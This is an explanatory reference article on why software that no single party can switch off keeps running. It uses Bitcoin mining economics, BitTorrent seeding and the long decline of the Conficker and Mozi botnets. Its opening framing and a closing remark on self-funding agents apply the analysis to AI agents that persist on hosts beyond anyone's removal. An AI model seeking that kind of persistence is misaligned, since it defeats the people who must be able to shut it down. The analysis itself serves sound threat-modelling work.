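# Why some systems that nobody can switch off keep running: willing participants and neglect

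## How software keeps running when no one party can switch it off

Some software runs on thousands or millions of machines that belong to different people, so no single person, company or government can turn all of it off. Examples include Bitcoin, file-sharing networks and many computer worms. Some of these systems last because the people who control the machines want the software there. Others last even though those people would rather be rid of the software, because they haven't noticed it, don't know how to remove it, or never get round to it. Anyone trying to shut down such a system needs to know which reason applies. The same question now comes up for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act over many steps.

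Bitcoin has no head office that could order miners to carry on or to stop. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record, and the winner collects new coins plus fees. In December 2026, at an electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, one fairly new machine earned about $5.14 a day and used $4.37 of power, according to Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*. The remaining 77 cents, before repairs, extra cooling and the price of the machine, gives its owner a small reason to keep it running. An older model from the same manufacturer lost about a dollar a day at the same power price, so an owner who tracks the figures will probably turn it off.

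The second case is an office computer at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany. In April 2016, staff preparing an upgrade found viruses on office equipment and on a system for modelling the movement of fuel rods, as the BBC's *German nuclear plant hit by computer viruses* reported. One of them was Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that dates from 2008 and that its creators had abandoned years before. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says someone had probably carried it in by accident on a USB stick. The plant's network had no internet connection, so the worm could not have contacted its creators anyway. Nobody was directing this copy of Conficker or making money from it, and it was still there because nobody had removed it.

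### Hosts, controllers and operators

A *host* is a machine or account on which a copy of the system runs. The mining computer and the infected office PC are both hosts. The *host controller* is the person or organisation able to remove the system from that host. For the mining computer this is the miner, and for the office PC it is the power company, not the employee who uses it. Sometimes the power to remove the system is split. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, describe factories and utilities whose contracts with equipment vendors forbid them to modify their own computers. An internet provider is not a host controller, because it can warn a customer or cut off the connection but the program stays on the customer's machine.

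The *operator* is whoever directs the system as a whole, if anyone does. Bitcoin has no operator. A *botnet*, which is a collection of infected machines that take orders from an outsider without their owners' consent, normally starts out with one. The Sality botnet was active for 23 years before police in several countries took it down in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted*).

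In the simplest design, infected machines fetch their instructions from a *command-and-control server*, a computer that the operator runs. This gives defenders an obvious target, so botnet authors have looked for ways to hide or multiply the server. Early versions of Conficker tried 250 newly generated web addresses every day, and its authors needed to register only one of them to reach the infected machines. Defenders worked out how the worm generated its list, took over the addresses and pointed them at their own servers. Such a server, called a *sinkhole*, receives the connections that infected machines make to their former operator and records where each one came from. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, notes that national response teams receive this information to help with cleaning up. The sinkhole cuts the infected machines off from the operator but does not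 remove the program from them.

Other systems do without a central server. In a *peer-to-peer* network, each host keeps a list of some of the others and exchanges data with them directly. BitTorrent, a method of sharing files, is a familiar example. A *seeder* is a BitTorrent user who has the whole file and leaves the program running so that others can copy it. Most seeders are unpaid.

The same terms apply to an AI agent. The agent consists of stored instructions, a memory and a set of tools, which sit on a host, often a rented cloud account. The language model it uses may run on another company's computers. The host controller is still whoever can remove the agent from its machine or account, though the company that supplies the model can disrupt the agent's operation.

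### Counting arrivals and departures

Whatever the reason for a system's survival, the arithmetic is the same. Let N(t) be the number of hosts at the start of some period, J(t) the number that join during it and L(t) the number that leave. Then

N(t+1) = N(t) + J(t) − L(t).

The system grows when more hosts join than leave and shrinks when the reverse is true. Shutting it down means keeping departures above arrivals until no hosts are left.

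People who fight botnets often settle for less than removing every copy. Once defenders had cut Conficker off from its authors, the worm could do little except spread. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the sinkhole's records to show that nearly a million machines still carried it six years later. In the typical country, the number of infected machines was falling by 37% a year. At that constant rate, one million infections would take about thirty years to fall to one.

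A network can also stay about the same size while the devices in it keep changing. Mozi is a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. Late in 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that disabled the malware on the devices it reached. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports that the network still had about 12,500 infected hosts on an average day over ten months in 2025, with no clear downward trend, although many people had thought the update ended Mozi. The median infection lasted only about ten hours, and the mean about two days.

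Those figures fit together only if several thousand new infections replace those that end each day, a rough estimate that assumes the lifetimes are representative. Some of these are presumably reinfections, since a device that catches Mozi again appears in the data under a new identifier. Cleaning devices faster would help, but the population will hold up as long as infected devices can reach vulnerable ones. Mozi keeps spreading with no sign of an operator at work. The newest security flaw it exploits dates from 2022, and Mohammed and colleagues saw no new instructions circulating.

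A host that someone has switched off still belongs in the count if it can come back. Carhart and Hoff give the example of a contractor's laptop that sits in a cabinet between visits and can reinfect a freshly cleaned network when it is next taken out. Reaching zero hosts is more final for some systems than for others. A worm spreads from infected hosts, so new infections stop when the last copy is gone. If people want a system and have kept the software, they can start it again even after the count reaches zero.

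### The informed-removal test

This reference uses a working definition to classify why hosts stay, which the arithmetic does not show. Suppose the host controller learned exactly what was running on the host and could remove it without effort. The software's persistence on that host is *willing* if the controller would keep it and *by neglect* if the controller would remove it.

The miner hardly needs the thought experiment. Miners know what their machines are doing and can pull the plug, so a machine that stays on is there willingly. This can change from one week to the next, and the owner of the older, loss-making model may already have changed their mind. At Gundremmingen, events more or less ran the test for real. The plant's owner learned about the infection, and staff then checked and cleaned more than 1,000 computers, according to the BBC. Nobody argued for keeping Conficker. (Idaho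 National Laboratory counts 18 infected systems where the BBC counts 18 infected USB sticks, but both accounts have the owner removing the worm as soon as it knew.)

Some infections persist because removing them takes effort and carries risk. Lesley Carhart and Jan Hoff respond to security incidents at Dragos, a company that protects industrial computer systems, and they regularly meet owners who know about an infection and leave it alone. Carhart (2026) writes in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* that it isn't unusual to find between 10 and 70 different worms in one industrial network, on computers too old for modern security software and too important to take out of service. Even when a patch exists, the plant may be able to stop to install it only once or twice a year. A botched cleanup can leave staff unable to monitor a chemical process while it is running, which may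 well be worse than leaving the worm in place.

Carhart and Hoff therefore accept that leaving an infection in place is sometimes the right decision, provided that the owner documents it and keeps watching. They call this "informed deferral". It is still persistence by neglect, even though the owner is fully informed, because the plant would delete Conficker if it could do so with no risk and no downtime. A test based only on whether the owner knew would wrongly count these worms as welcome.

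In this reference, "neglect" means only that a system is still there because nobody has removed it, and that nobody with the power to remove it wants it to stay. The term implies no blame. Carhart and Hoff say the age of industrial equipment is "not negligence", because replacing a control system can take new certification, long downtime and millions of dollars.

The test applies to each machine separately, so one system can keep running on some machines because people are willing to run it and on others through neglect. Some cases are hard to judge even for a single machine. The test also depends on what people *would* do, which makes inaction poor evidence. Someone who likes the program and someone who has never heard of it both leave it alone. People's behavior once they know about the program and can easily remove it is much better evidence.

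### Resilience and dependence

Two other explanations for long-lived systems are easy to confuse with these. One is *technical resilience*, a system's ability to keep working after it loses some of its hosts. Mozi is highly resilient. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 hosts that stayed active throughout their measurements of the network's structure. These made up 0.02% of the network, yet 71% of the other hosts had them on their contact lists at some point. These stable hosts help the remaining devices find one another even when thousands of ordinary devices drop out each day.

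Resilience describes what happens to the network when hosts leave, but it doesn't explain why they stay or why new ones join. Mozi's communications are built on the BitTorrent protocol, which seeders also use. A seeder's computer and a hijacked router can therefore belong to networks of similar design, even though their owners would give opposite answers to the informed-removal test. A system can also last without much of the resilience its operator cares about. Conficker's link to its creators broke in 2009, but the worm stayed on people's machines.

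In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), the cryptographer Ralph Merkle describes Bitcoin as a new form of life. His well-known description combines two ideas, resilience and willing hosts. He writes that Bitcoin would survive a nuclear war that destroyed half the planet, and that it "lives because it can pay people to keep it alive". Willing hosts seem to me more basic than resilience, and Merkle's account of how Bitcoin could die supports this. If people stop wanting the service, there is no money to pay hosts, so nobody hosts it, however much spare capacity there is.

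The other explanation is *dependence*, where people keep a system they dislike because they cannot do without it. Carhart and Hoff describe the sort of refinery that still runs control software installed in 2003 on Windows XP. Its managers may well hate that software, but they would keep it even if they could delete it with a single keystroke, because the refinery stops without it. The test makes removal effortless but leaves its consequences in place, so by the letter of the test the software counts as willingly kept. That is a real limitation, because the test records the choice but not how the person choosing feels about it. In practice, that feeling affects what would end the arrangement. Enthusiasts would stop only if they lost interest or found that the costs had gone up, whereas the refinery would switch tomorrow if somebody offered a replacement that worked.

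The same refinery computer may also carry the Conficker worm. The managers depend on the computer and its control software but not on the worm, which survives because the computer is too valuable to tamper with.

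## Systems kept running by people who want them

A system run by willing participants lasts only while enough of them have a reason to continue. Under the *participation condition*, a participant stays while the benefit of running the system is at least as great as the cost. The only benefit to volunteers who lend their computers to a political attack on a website is the sense of having helped, which can be enough. The costs include electricity, equipment, any legal risk and whatever the participant could have earned by using the equipment for something else.

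Few people write this sum down. Bitcoin miners do, because almost everything in it has a market price.

### What one mining machine earns

Miners compete by guessing numbers. A miner adds an arbitrary number to a batch of recent transactions, called a block, and runs the result through a scrambling function. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins the block. Otherwise the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a practical shortcut, so over time miners win blocks in proportion to the number of guesses they make.

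The newer of the two machines Belov compares, an Antminer S21 XP, makes 270 trillion guesses a second. The whole network made about 1,039 billion billion guesses a second, or 1,039 exahashes per second (EH/s), in late November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). One such machine therefore made about one in every 3.85 million of the network's guesses.

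Each block pays 3.125 new bitcoins and the network aims for 144 blocks a day, which makes 450 bitcoins. Transaction fees add about 0.6%. Write h for the machine's speed, H for the network's, R for the bitcoins paid out each day and P for the price of one bitcoin. Then

expected daily income = (h ÷ H) × R × P.

On 5 December 2026 a bitcoin cost $43,230, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026). At that price the machine brings in an average of about $5.09 a day. (Belov's figure of $5.14 uses a reading from the next day.) On its own the machine would win a block about once in 73 years, so most miners join pools, which combine many machines' guesses and pay each member a steady share.

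The machine uses 87.5 kilowatt-hours a day. Given its income, it breaks even when electricity costs about 5.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Above that price, an owner who cares only about money switches it off. For the older machine in Belov's comparison, the limit is about 3.4 cents.

The purchase price doesn't affect that decision, because the owner has already spent the money and can't recover it by leaving the machine idle, though selling the machine might recover some of it. Someone deciding whether to buy one has to count the price. With electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, the S21 XP earns about 71 cents a day after electricity, or roughly $1,040 over four years if nothing changed. A buyer who paid more than that would lose money, even before repairs and cooling. A slump therefore puts people off buying new machines well before it makes them turn off the ones they have.

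### How the difficulty adjustment works

The network pays out about 450 new bitcoins a day however many miners there are, because Bitcoin's software keeps adjusting how hard the guessing game is. The average number of guesses per block equals a number called the *difficulty* multiplied by 2³² (about 4.3 billion). The difficulty has been 145.09 trillion since 27 November 2026, so a block takes about 623 billion trillion guesses, or ten minutes at 1,039 EH/s.

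When miners leave, the guesses come more slowly and so do the blocks. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days, each computer that checks the record works out

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ the time the blocks really took).

A single adjustment can change the difficulty by at most a factor of four. Nobody has to approve the result, because all the computers do the same calculation from the same public record and reject any block that uses an easier target.

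BTC Mining Markets recorded two difficulty adjustments in November 2026, one in each direction. The difficulty first fell by 9.13% because the blocks that ended on 14 November had taken 15.4 days. Each guess was then more likely to win, so a given machine earned about 10% more bitcoin. Computing power then grew, and the next 2,016 blocks took only 13 days. The difficulty therefore rose by 7.61%, which cut each machine's bitcoin income by 7.08%.

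Suppose that a fifth of the computing power leaves straight after an adjustment, while the price of bitcoin stays put:

| | Before | A fifth has left, difficulty unchanged | After the next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (EH/s) | 1,039 | 831 | 831 |
| Difficulty (trillion) | 145 | 145 | 116 |
| Average time per block | 10 min | 12.5 min | 10 min |
| New bitcoins per day | 450 | 360 | 450 |
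| Daily income of one S21 XP | $5.09 | $5.09 | $6.36 |

The miners who stay earn nothing extra at first, because the chance that any one guess wins hasn't changed. Their income rises 25% after the adjustment, when the full 450 bitcoins a day go to four-fifths of the former computing power. The S21 XP would then break even with electricity at 7.3 cents. In general, if a fraction f of the computing power leaves, the income of the rest rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). The older machine, which loses money at five cents, would break even at that price once about 32% of the computing power had left.

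Departures therefore tend to limit themselves. A miner on the edge of quitting would much rather somebody else quit first.

### When the adjustment is too small or too late

The rule steadies the number of bitcoins that miners receive, but not their price. Over the 2,016 blocks that ended on 14 November, the price fell 21%, from $81,287 to $64,115. The 10% gain from the adjustment made up less than half of the loss.

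Conditions were harsher in early December. Belov reports that on 6 December a petahash per second (a thousandth of an EH/s) earned $19.04 a day, a record low and about 27% less than a week before. The next adjustment was forecast to cut mining difficulty by 6.59%, which would raise that income to a little over $20. Departures alone would reverse the week's fall only if more than a quarter of the network left.

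A year of falling income had already changed which machines were worth running. In December 2025, Harper, Thomson and colleagues put the same measure at about $37 in *Why is Bitcoin Mining Hashrate Falling?*. With electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine could then use up to 31 joules per trillion guesses and still cover its power bill. The mid-generation models in many large mining halls use 29.5 joules, so they barely covered theirs. At $19.04 the cut-off is about 16 joules, which rules out those models but not the S21 XP, which uses 13.5.

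Timing is another weakness, because the software schedules adjustments by counting blocks, not days. If half the computing power left just after an adjustment, the next one would be 28 days away instead of 14. If nine-tenths left, it would be 140 days away, with a block every 100 minutes. After that adjustment, the factor-of-four limit would still leave blocks arriving every 25 minutes for another five weeks. Meanwhile, low income would drive out more miners and delay the adjustment further. Users tired of waiting for payments to clear might sell their coins, lowering the price again. In principle, a fast enough collapse could stall the network before the next adjustment.

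Many miners who leave are back within hours. Harper and colleagues describe miners on the Texas grid who shut down when the price of power rises above what mining earns and can restart when it drops.

### China's 2021 mining ban

The adjustment was severely tested in June 2021, when the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining. China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China’s Bitcoin mining exodus*, but it was still by far the largest mining country.

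Computing power worldwide fell by 38% in June, as Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reported. The low point was 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, a single-day figure from Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). (Estimates for a single day are noisy, because they depend on how lucky miners were with their guesses.)

If the price holds, the loss of 38% of the network's computing power raises the remaining miners' income by about 61% once the difficulty adjusts. Anyone outside China with spare electricity therefore had a good reason to plug in the machines that Chinese owners could no longer run openly. Computing power began to recover in July. On 21 December it reached 193.64 EH/s, almost the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s. The difficulty took 253 days to regain its old peak, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty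 Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

The United States gained most. Its share of total computing power rose from 16.8% at the end of April to 35.4% at the end of August, while Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Those percentages exaggerate the migration because the total had shrunk, but American computing power still grew from about 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Kazakhstan's mining peaked in October, and then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work.

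Some of China's miners seem never to have stopped. Mining pools reported no computing power from China in July and August, then 30.47 EH/s in September, over a fifth of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many miners kept working through the summer behind foreign proxy servers, which disguise a machine's location, and became less careful as time passed after the ban. The Centre's data also showed mining in Germany and Ireland, where its researchers knew of no meaningful activity.

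That undercuts Rauchs's October conclusion that Chinese miners had all stopped at the same time. It also means that some of the apparent growth abroad may have been machines in China whose location was hidden.

Later figures support this. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) cites an estimate by Luxor, a mining services company, that China had 14% of the world's computing power for mining in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives an estimate of 115 EH/s for the third quarter of 2026. Even the lower figure is probably more than China had when mining was legal, since its share then was 46% of a network of roughly 190 EH/s, which is under 90 EH/s. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so the industry doesn't necessarily use more electricity than it did.

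Location data are easy to fake, but sales figures offer a separate check. According to a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025), China accounted for 2.8% of revenue at Canaan, a maker of mining machines, in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A miner named Wang, quoted in the report, started up in Xinjiang in late 2024 because the region generates more electricity than it can send elsewhere. Duke Huang, in Sichuan, also quoted, had given up mining because of the ban, although some of his friends had recently gone back to it. The ban raised the cost of mining for everyone in China, but mining was still worthwhile for people with cheap enough electricity.

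Enforcement can change that calculation again. Harper and colleagues describe inspections in Xinjiang in December 2025 that led to widespread shutdowns. Officials didn't formally confiscate the machines, but some went into government-controlled warehouses, where their owners couldn't simply switch them back on.

### Miners who moved into AI

A profitable miner can still have good reason to leave if someone else will pay more for the same electricity. During 2025 and 2026, AI companies paid more because they needed sites with large power connections, which big mining firms already had.

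Core Scientific, once one of North America's largest listed miners, shows the difference in pay. Its 590-megawatt contract with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing for AI, should bring in $10.2 billion over 12 years, or about $1.4 million per megawatt per year, according to crypto.news' *Core Scientific dumps Bitcoin for AI data centers*. In July 2026 Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements, tied to a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, that cover about 530 megawatts. Their potential revenue is more than $14 billion, or nearly $1.8 million per megawatt per year.

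A megawatt powers about 274 of the S21 XP machines. At early December's prices they would earn about $510,000 a year, leaving about $71,000 after electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. But December was an unusually bad month. In March 2026 a petahash per second earned an average of $31.27 a day, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2026), and at that rate the same machines would earn about $845,000 a year. AI hosting also needs more expensive buildings and cooling, so comparing revenue alone overstates its advantage. The gap is still wide, and with long contracts the landlord doesn't have to watch the price of bitcoin.

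Core Scientific mined 57% less bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific 2025 earnings*. It then paid $42 million to exit a mining deal with the payments company Block, as TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Pays $42M to Exit Block’s Bitcoin Mining Deal* (2026) reported. As of November 2026, it planned to stop its own mining by the end of the year. Other miners are making similar changes, and Philpot counts more than $70 billion of AI and similar computing contracts among listed miners.

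Bitcoin's mining difficulty peaked at 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025 and had fallen by about 20% by mid-June 2026. It recovered to 148.36 trillion by the end of October. By 7 November it had gone 374 days without a new record, compared with 253 days after the Chinese ban.

The price of bitcoin also roughly halved between October 2025 and the middle of 2026, and Philpot treats this as the main cause of the decline, with AI as a slower change on top of it. The autumn recovery supports that reading. Computing power in late October was about 13% above its July level, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026), although mining companies were still moving into AI. Over the same period, the price rose from the low $60,000s to about $81,000.

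AI may matter more in the long run. After the Chinese ban, owners could ship their machines to other sites, but a mining firm that signs a 15-year lease with an AI company gives up the site and its power connection. The machines may be moved somewhere with cheaper electricity, where whoever runs them will benefit from the difficulty adjustment, but the building is unlikely to be used for bitcoin mining again for a long time. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that the bigger unknown is how much of this capacity will ever come back.

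### Does Bitcoin live because it pays?

Merkle's 2016 argument that Bitcoin stays alive by paying people depends on several premises, and some of them hold up better than others.

People pay to use Bitcoin, but not very much. Over the 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026, miners collected 38.69 bitcoins in fees and 6,300 in new coins. More than 99% of their reward came from new coins, which are worth something only because other people want to own them. At early December's price, fees for the entire network came to about $120,000 a day, against $19.5 million from new coins. The reward in new coins halves about every four years, so unless the price keeps rising, fees will eventually have to make up much more of miners' income.

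The next premise, that the software itself pays whoever does the work, is only partly true of Bitcoin. Mining is strong evidence for it, since the software pays miners and kept paying those in China after their government had forbidden them to earn the money. But Bitcoin also relies on many volunteers who run *nodes*, which are computers that keep a full copy of the record and check each new block. These volunteers get no reward from the network.

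Merkle also assumes that anyone anywhere can run a copy of the code, and that the other copies will discard a corrupted one. If so, force can end Bitcoin only by reaching every server in every country. The events of 2021 are good evidence that a ban in one country isn't enough, even when that country has nearly half the computing power, but we can't infer from them what would happen if most large countries acted together.

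Merkle accepts that a system which survives by paying people will stop when the pay stops, but the pay can fall a long way first. Suppose that bitcoin's price fell by 90% and nine-tenths of the computing power was withdrawn. Once the difficulty had adjusted, each remaining machine would earn ten times as many bitcoins, each worth a tenth as much, so its income in dollars would be the same as before. There is therefore no particular price at which the last miner has to give up.

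Bitcoin would become less secure long before mining stopped. Anyone who controls more than half of the computing power used for mining can rewrite recent blocks and spend the same coins twice. If the network shrank to a tenth of its size, an attacker would need only about a tenth as much computing power, and plenty of idle machines would be for sale. Users would then have good reason to sell their coins, which would lower the price and miners' pay again. The objection is right that Bitcoin depends on this pay, but Bitcoin would more likely lose security and users slowly, with a few miners still at work.

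Users could also lose faith in bitcoin for reasons unrelated to miners' costs, and cheap electricity would not prevent that. When bitcoin fell to $40,906.74 on 5 December 2026, attention turned to whether AI could threaten its encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74* (2026).

Bitcoin may be able to keep running even if miners aren't paid. When it began in 2009, its coins had no market price, and a few enthusiasts mined them anyway. They or others like them could do so again, though hardly anyone would trust the network with their savings. Merkle expected people to build other programs that pay for their own upkeep, an idea since revived in self-funding AI agents.

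### Seeding files without pay

People have shared enormous numbers of files over BitTorrent, although it has had no general system of payment for most of its history. The software cuts a file into pieces, which users swap with one another while they download. It favours those who upload in return, so people have a selfish reason to share until their own copy is complete. Those who keep sharing after that, called seeders, give up some bandwidth and disk space, and take a legal risk if the file is under copyright, for little more than the satisfaction of helping.

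When a seeder leaves, the others gain no new reason to stay. If anything, they get more requests and their connections slow down. Once the last complete copy goes offline, new downloads soon stall, unless the people still connected have every piece between them. The file may well survive on hundreds of disks, and any of those owners could make it available again by reopening the program, but they'd have to know that somebody wanted it.

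Most BitTorrent users leave soon after their download finishes. In *The BitTorrent P2P File-Sharing System*, Pouwelse, Garbacki, Epema and Sips (2005) followed 53,883 users who had finished downloading a file. After one hour, 17% were still online, and after ten hours, 3.1% were. After 100 hours, 183 users remained.

Demand for a file also fades. Guo, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *Measurements, Analysis, and Modeling of BitTorrent-like Systems*, found that the arrival rate of new downloaders falls exponentially after the first rush. Suppose 20 people a day finish downloading a file at first, each then seeds it for half a day on average, and demand halves every week. The file starts with about ten seeders (20 × ½) and is down to an average of one after 23 days. If people come and go independently, there will then be no seeders about 37% of the time.

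If everyone seeds for twice as long, the file starts with 20 seeders and takes 30 days to get down to one, only a week longer than before. One person who leaves a computer on for years does far more to keep the file available, so the 183 people who stayed probably mattered more than the tens of thousands who left.

*Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (Kaune, Cuevas Rumín, Tyson and colleagues, 2010) studied about 46,000 shared files or collections and found that 38% became unavailable within a month. These measurements date from a time of slower connections, so the exact figures may not hold today, but people still get no reward for staying connected after their download finishes.

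Some private BitTorrent sites reward members who share by letting them stay. These sites admit members by invitation, record how much each one uploads and downloads, and can remove those whose ratio of uploads to downloads drops too low. *Public and Private BitTorrent Communities* (Meulpolder et al., 2010) measured more than half a million users across five public and private communities. The private ones had much faster downloads, more seeders for each downloader and longer seeding times. The ratio rule may not explain the whole difference, because people who seek out an invitation are probably more willing to share to begin with.

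A ratio rule restores some of the feedback that Bitcoin has. If other seeders of a file leave, those who remain do more of the uploading and earn more credit, provided that anyone still wants the file. Credit is scarce because every upload is somebody else's download, so the site's overall ratio can't rise above one unless the site gives credit away. Members may therefore leave their computers on for days, waiting for someone to download from them.

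One group usually runs the server that stores the ratios, which is a weakness. If the site closes, members can no longer use their credit, and anyone who keeps seeding earns nothing for it.

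## Systems kept running because nobody removes them

A miner has to keep choosing to stay, if only by paying the power bill, but a computer stays infected without any decision by its owner until somebody cleans it or throws it out. How long the infected population lasts therefore depends largely on the *cleanup rate*, the share of infected hosts that leave it in a given period. Conficker provides the best evidence on that rate, because its creators lost control of it within months and defenders then logged connections from infected machines for years.

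### How Conficker lost its authors

Conficker appeared in November 2008, shortly after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that the worm exploited. Infected machines scanned the internet for others that lacked the patch and weren't behind a firewall. Asghari and colleagues recount that a third of machines were still unpatched in January 2009. On 29 December 2008 the worm's creators released a second version, which could also spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords.

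The worm was hard to remove. According to DomainTools, it turned off several Windows services, including automatic updates, the built-in Defender security program and error reporting. It also blocked popular security websites, so owners who suspected an infection would have had trouble downloading a removal tool. Most owners had little reason to suspect one, because the worm had turned off the parts of Windows that might have warned them.

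In late January 2009, defenders formed the Conficker Working Group, which brought together Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the bodies that manage internet domain names. The group mainly tried to register or block the 250 addresses the worm generated each day before its authors could use them. This mostly worked, but in March two small mistakes let the authors reach part of the botnet and install a third version. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another.

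On 9 April Conficker's authors installed a fake antivirus program on the machines they could still reach. Close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for it. *Conficker* (Prince, 2010) describes "months of silence" after that and cites Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure, who thought Conficker had become a "headless botnet". In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business.

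The Conficker worm did not become rarer after its authors lost access to it. According to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's materials, more than seven million systems were infected in late October 2009, half a year after the fake antivirus episode. In the typical country, infections didn't peak until the end of 2010. The Working Group achieved its goal of keeping the authors out, but it named not cleaning up infected machines as its biggest failure.

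### Counting machines that keep changing address

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten used the sinkholes' logs from February 2009 to September 2014, which identify machines only by internet address. Most botnet data reflect attackers infecting new machines while defenders clean old ones, so it is hard to tell which side caused a rise or fall. Here the attackers had gone, and the defenders had released all their patches by early 2009, which left mostly a slow decline as individual machines lost the worm.

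The study covers the richer economies and other countries with large numbers of infections, 62 in total. The researchers left out India, where many customers of the same internet provider shared an address, and Malaysia, where the counts were missing for months at a time.

The hardest problem in the data was estimating the number of infected computers from the number of addresses. German internet providers typically gave each customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. Over a week, an infected computer in Germany might be counted seven times and one in the Netherlands only once. The error can be large even over a day. SecurityWeek reported that four million addresses were contacting a Conficker server daily, and estimated that they represented about two million computers.

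Asghari and colleagues limited double counting of machines whose addresses changed by averaging the number of different addresses seen each hour, since few machines change address within an hour. Many are switched off or silent during any given hour, so the count is too low, but it still gives a good estimate of how fast the number is falling if the missing share stays about the same.

The sinkholes sometimes failed, once for several weeks, which made it look as if infections had vanished and then come back. The researchers therefore threw out the 10% of weekly readings furthest from the typical level in the surrounding two months. They also divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers to compare large countries with small ones.

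They then fitted two curves to each country's data. Up to the peak, the number of infected machines follows *logistic growth*, which starts fast and levels off as the worm runs out of machines to infect:

bots(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

K is the ceiling, r is the speed of growth and t₀ is the point at which the number reaches half the ceiling. After the peak, the number follows *exponential decay*, which means that it falls by the same percentage every week:

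bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − tₚ)).

H is the height of the peak, tₚ is when it came and γ (gamma) is the decay rate.

The two curves fit well, accounting for at least 95% of the variation over time in every country. A successful campaign or a popular new removal tool should have left a sudden step in the line, but there are almost none. China has one in late 2010, which may come from a change in its internet addresses. No outside event explains the start of the decline either, since the patches came long before it and the arrests came after. Conficker seems to have declined because it ran out of machines to infect.

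### Fifteen years to lose a thousandfold

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week. The *half-life*, the time in which half the infections disappear, is the value of t for which e^(−0.009t) equals one half, which is 0.693 ÷ 0.009, or 77 weeks. Getting from a million infected machines to a thousand takes about ten half-lives. The exact calculation is 6.908 ÷ 0.009 = 768 weeks, or nearly 15 years.

Countries varied a good deal around that median:

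| | Decay rate per week | Fall per year | Half-life | From a million to a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow country | 0.005 | 23% | 139 weeks | 27 years |
| Median country | 0.009 | 37% | 77 weeks | 15 years |
| Fast country | 0.0133 | 50% | 52 weeks | 10 years |

Even in the quickest countries, which did slightly better than the bottom row, a botnet that nobody was running would have taken most of a decade to shrink to a thousandth of its original size.

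Countries differed far more in how many machines Conficker infected than in how quickly infections declined. At the peak, infections ranged from 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers, partly because some countries had more computers running Windows XP and Vista, the main versions the worm could infect. Among users of those versions, unlicensed software and technical development accounted for 78% of the remaining variation. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections at the peak as countries with little of it, and countries with low technical development had 2.2 times as many as those with high development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear that an update will disable their software. This leaves the flaw unpatched and prevents them from receiving Microsoft's removal tool.

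That analysis covers the height of the peak, so it provides little evidence about the speed of cleanup. Belarus had an unusually high peak and also the fastest decay of any country in the study.

The researchers wondered whether people were cleaning their computers at all, or just replacing them. They compared Conficker's decline with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista between January 2011 and June 2013. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows did. If owners of infected machines had bought new computers as quickly as everyone else, Conficker would have declined at least as fast as those versions, even if nobody had removed it. So these owners were probably slower than average to upgrade. Some of the 37% annual decline may simply come from people throwing away old computers.

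### What is left of Conficker

Worldwide counts become scarce after about 2016. DomainTools gives over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the outbreak, and Cluley, in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, gives over 600,000 shortly after the seven-year mark. Both figures roughly fit the decay curve. *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*, published by CyberScoop, reports the security company Trend Micro's total of 2.5 million infections in 2017, which probably doesn't mark a revival. Trend Micro counted infections over a whole year, so the same machine could presumably be counted more than once, while the sinkholes counted machines connecting at a given time. In Hong Kong, HKCERT, the city's computer emergency team, found 565 infected addresses in the first quarter of 2019.

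Applying the median rate of decline to a million machines in September 2014 gives about 3,000 at the end of 2026. That is probably much too low, because a constant rate assumes that every machine has the same chance of being cleaned or scrapped each week, which isn't true. A computer that controls a furnace may stay in use for decades, long after a family laptop would have been replaced.

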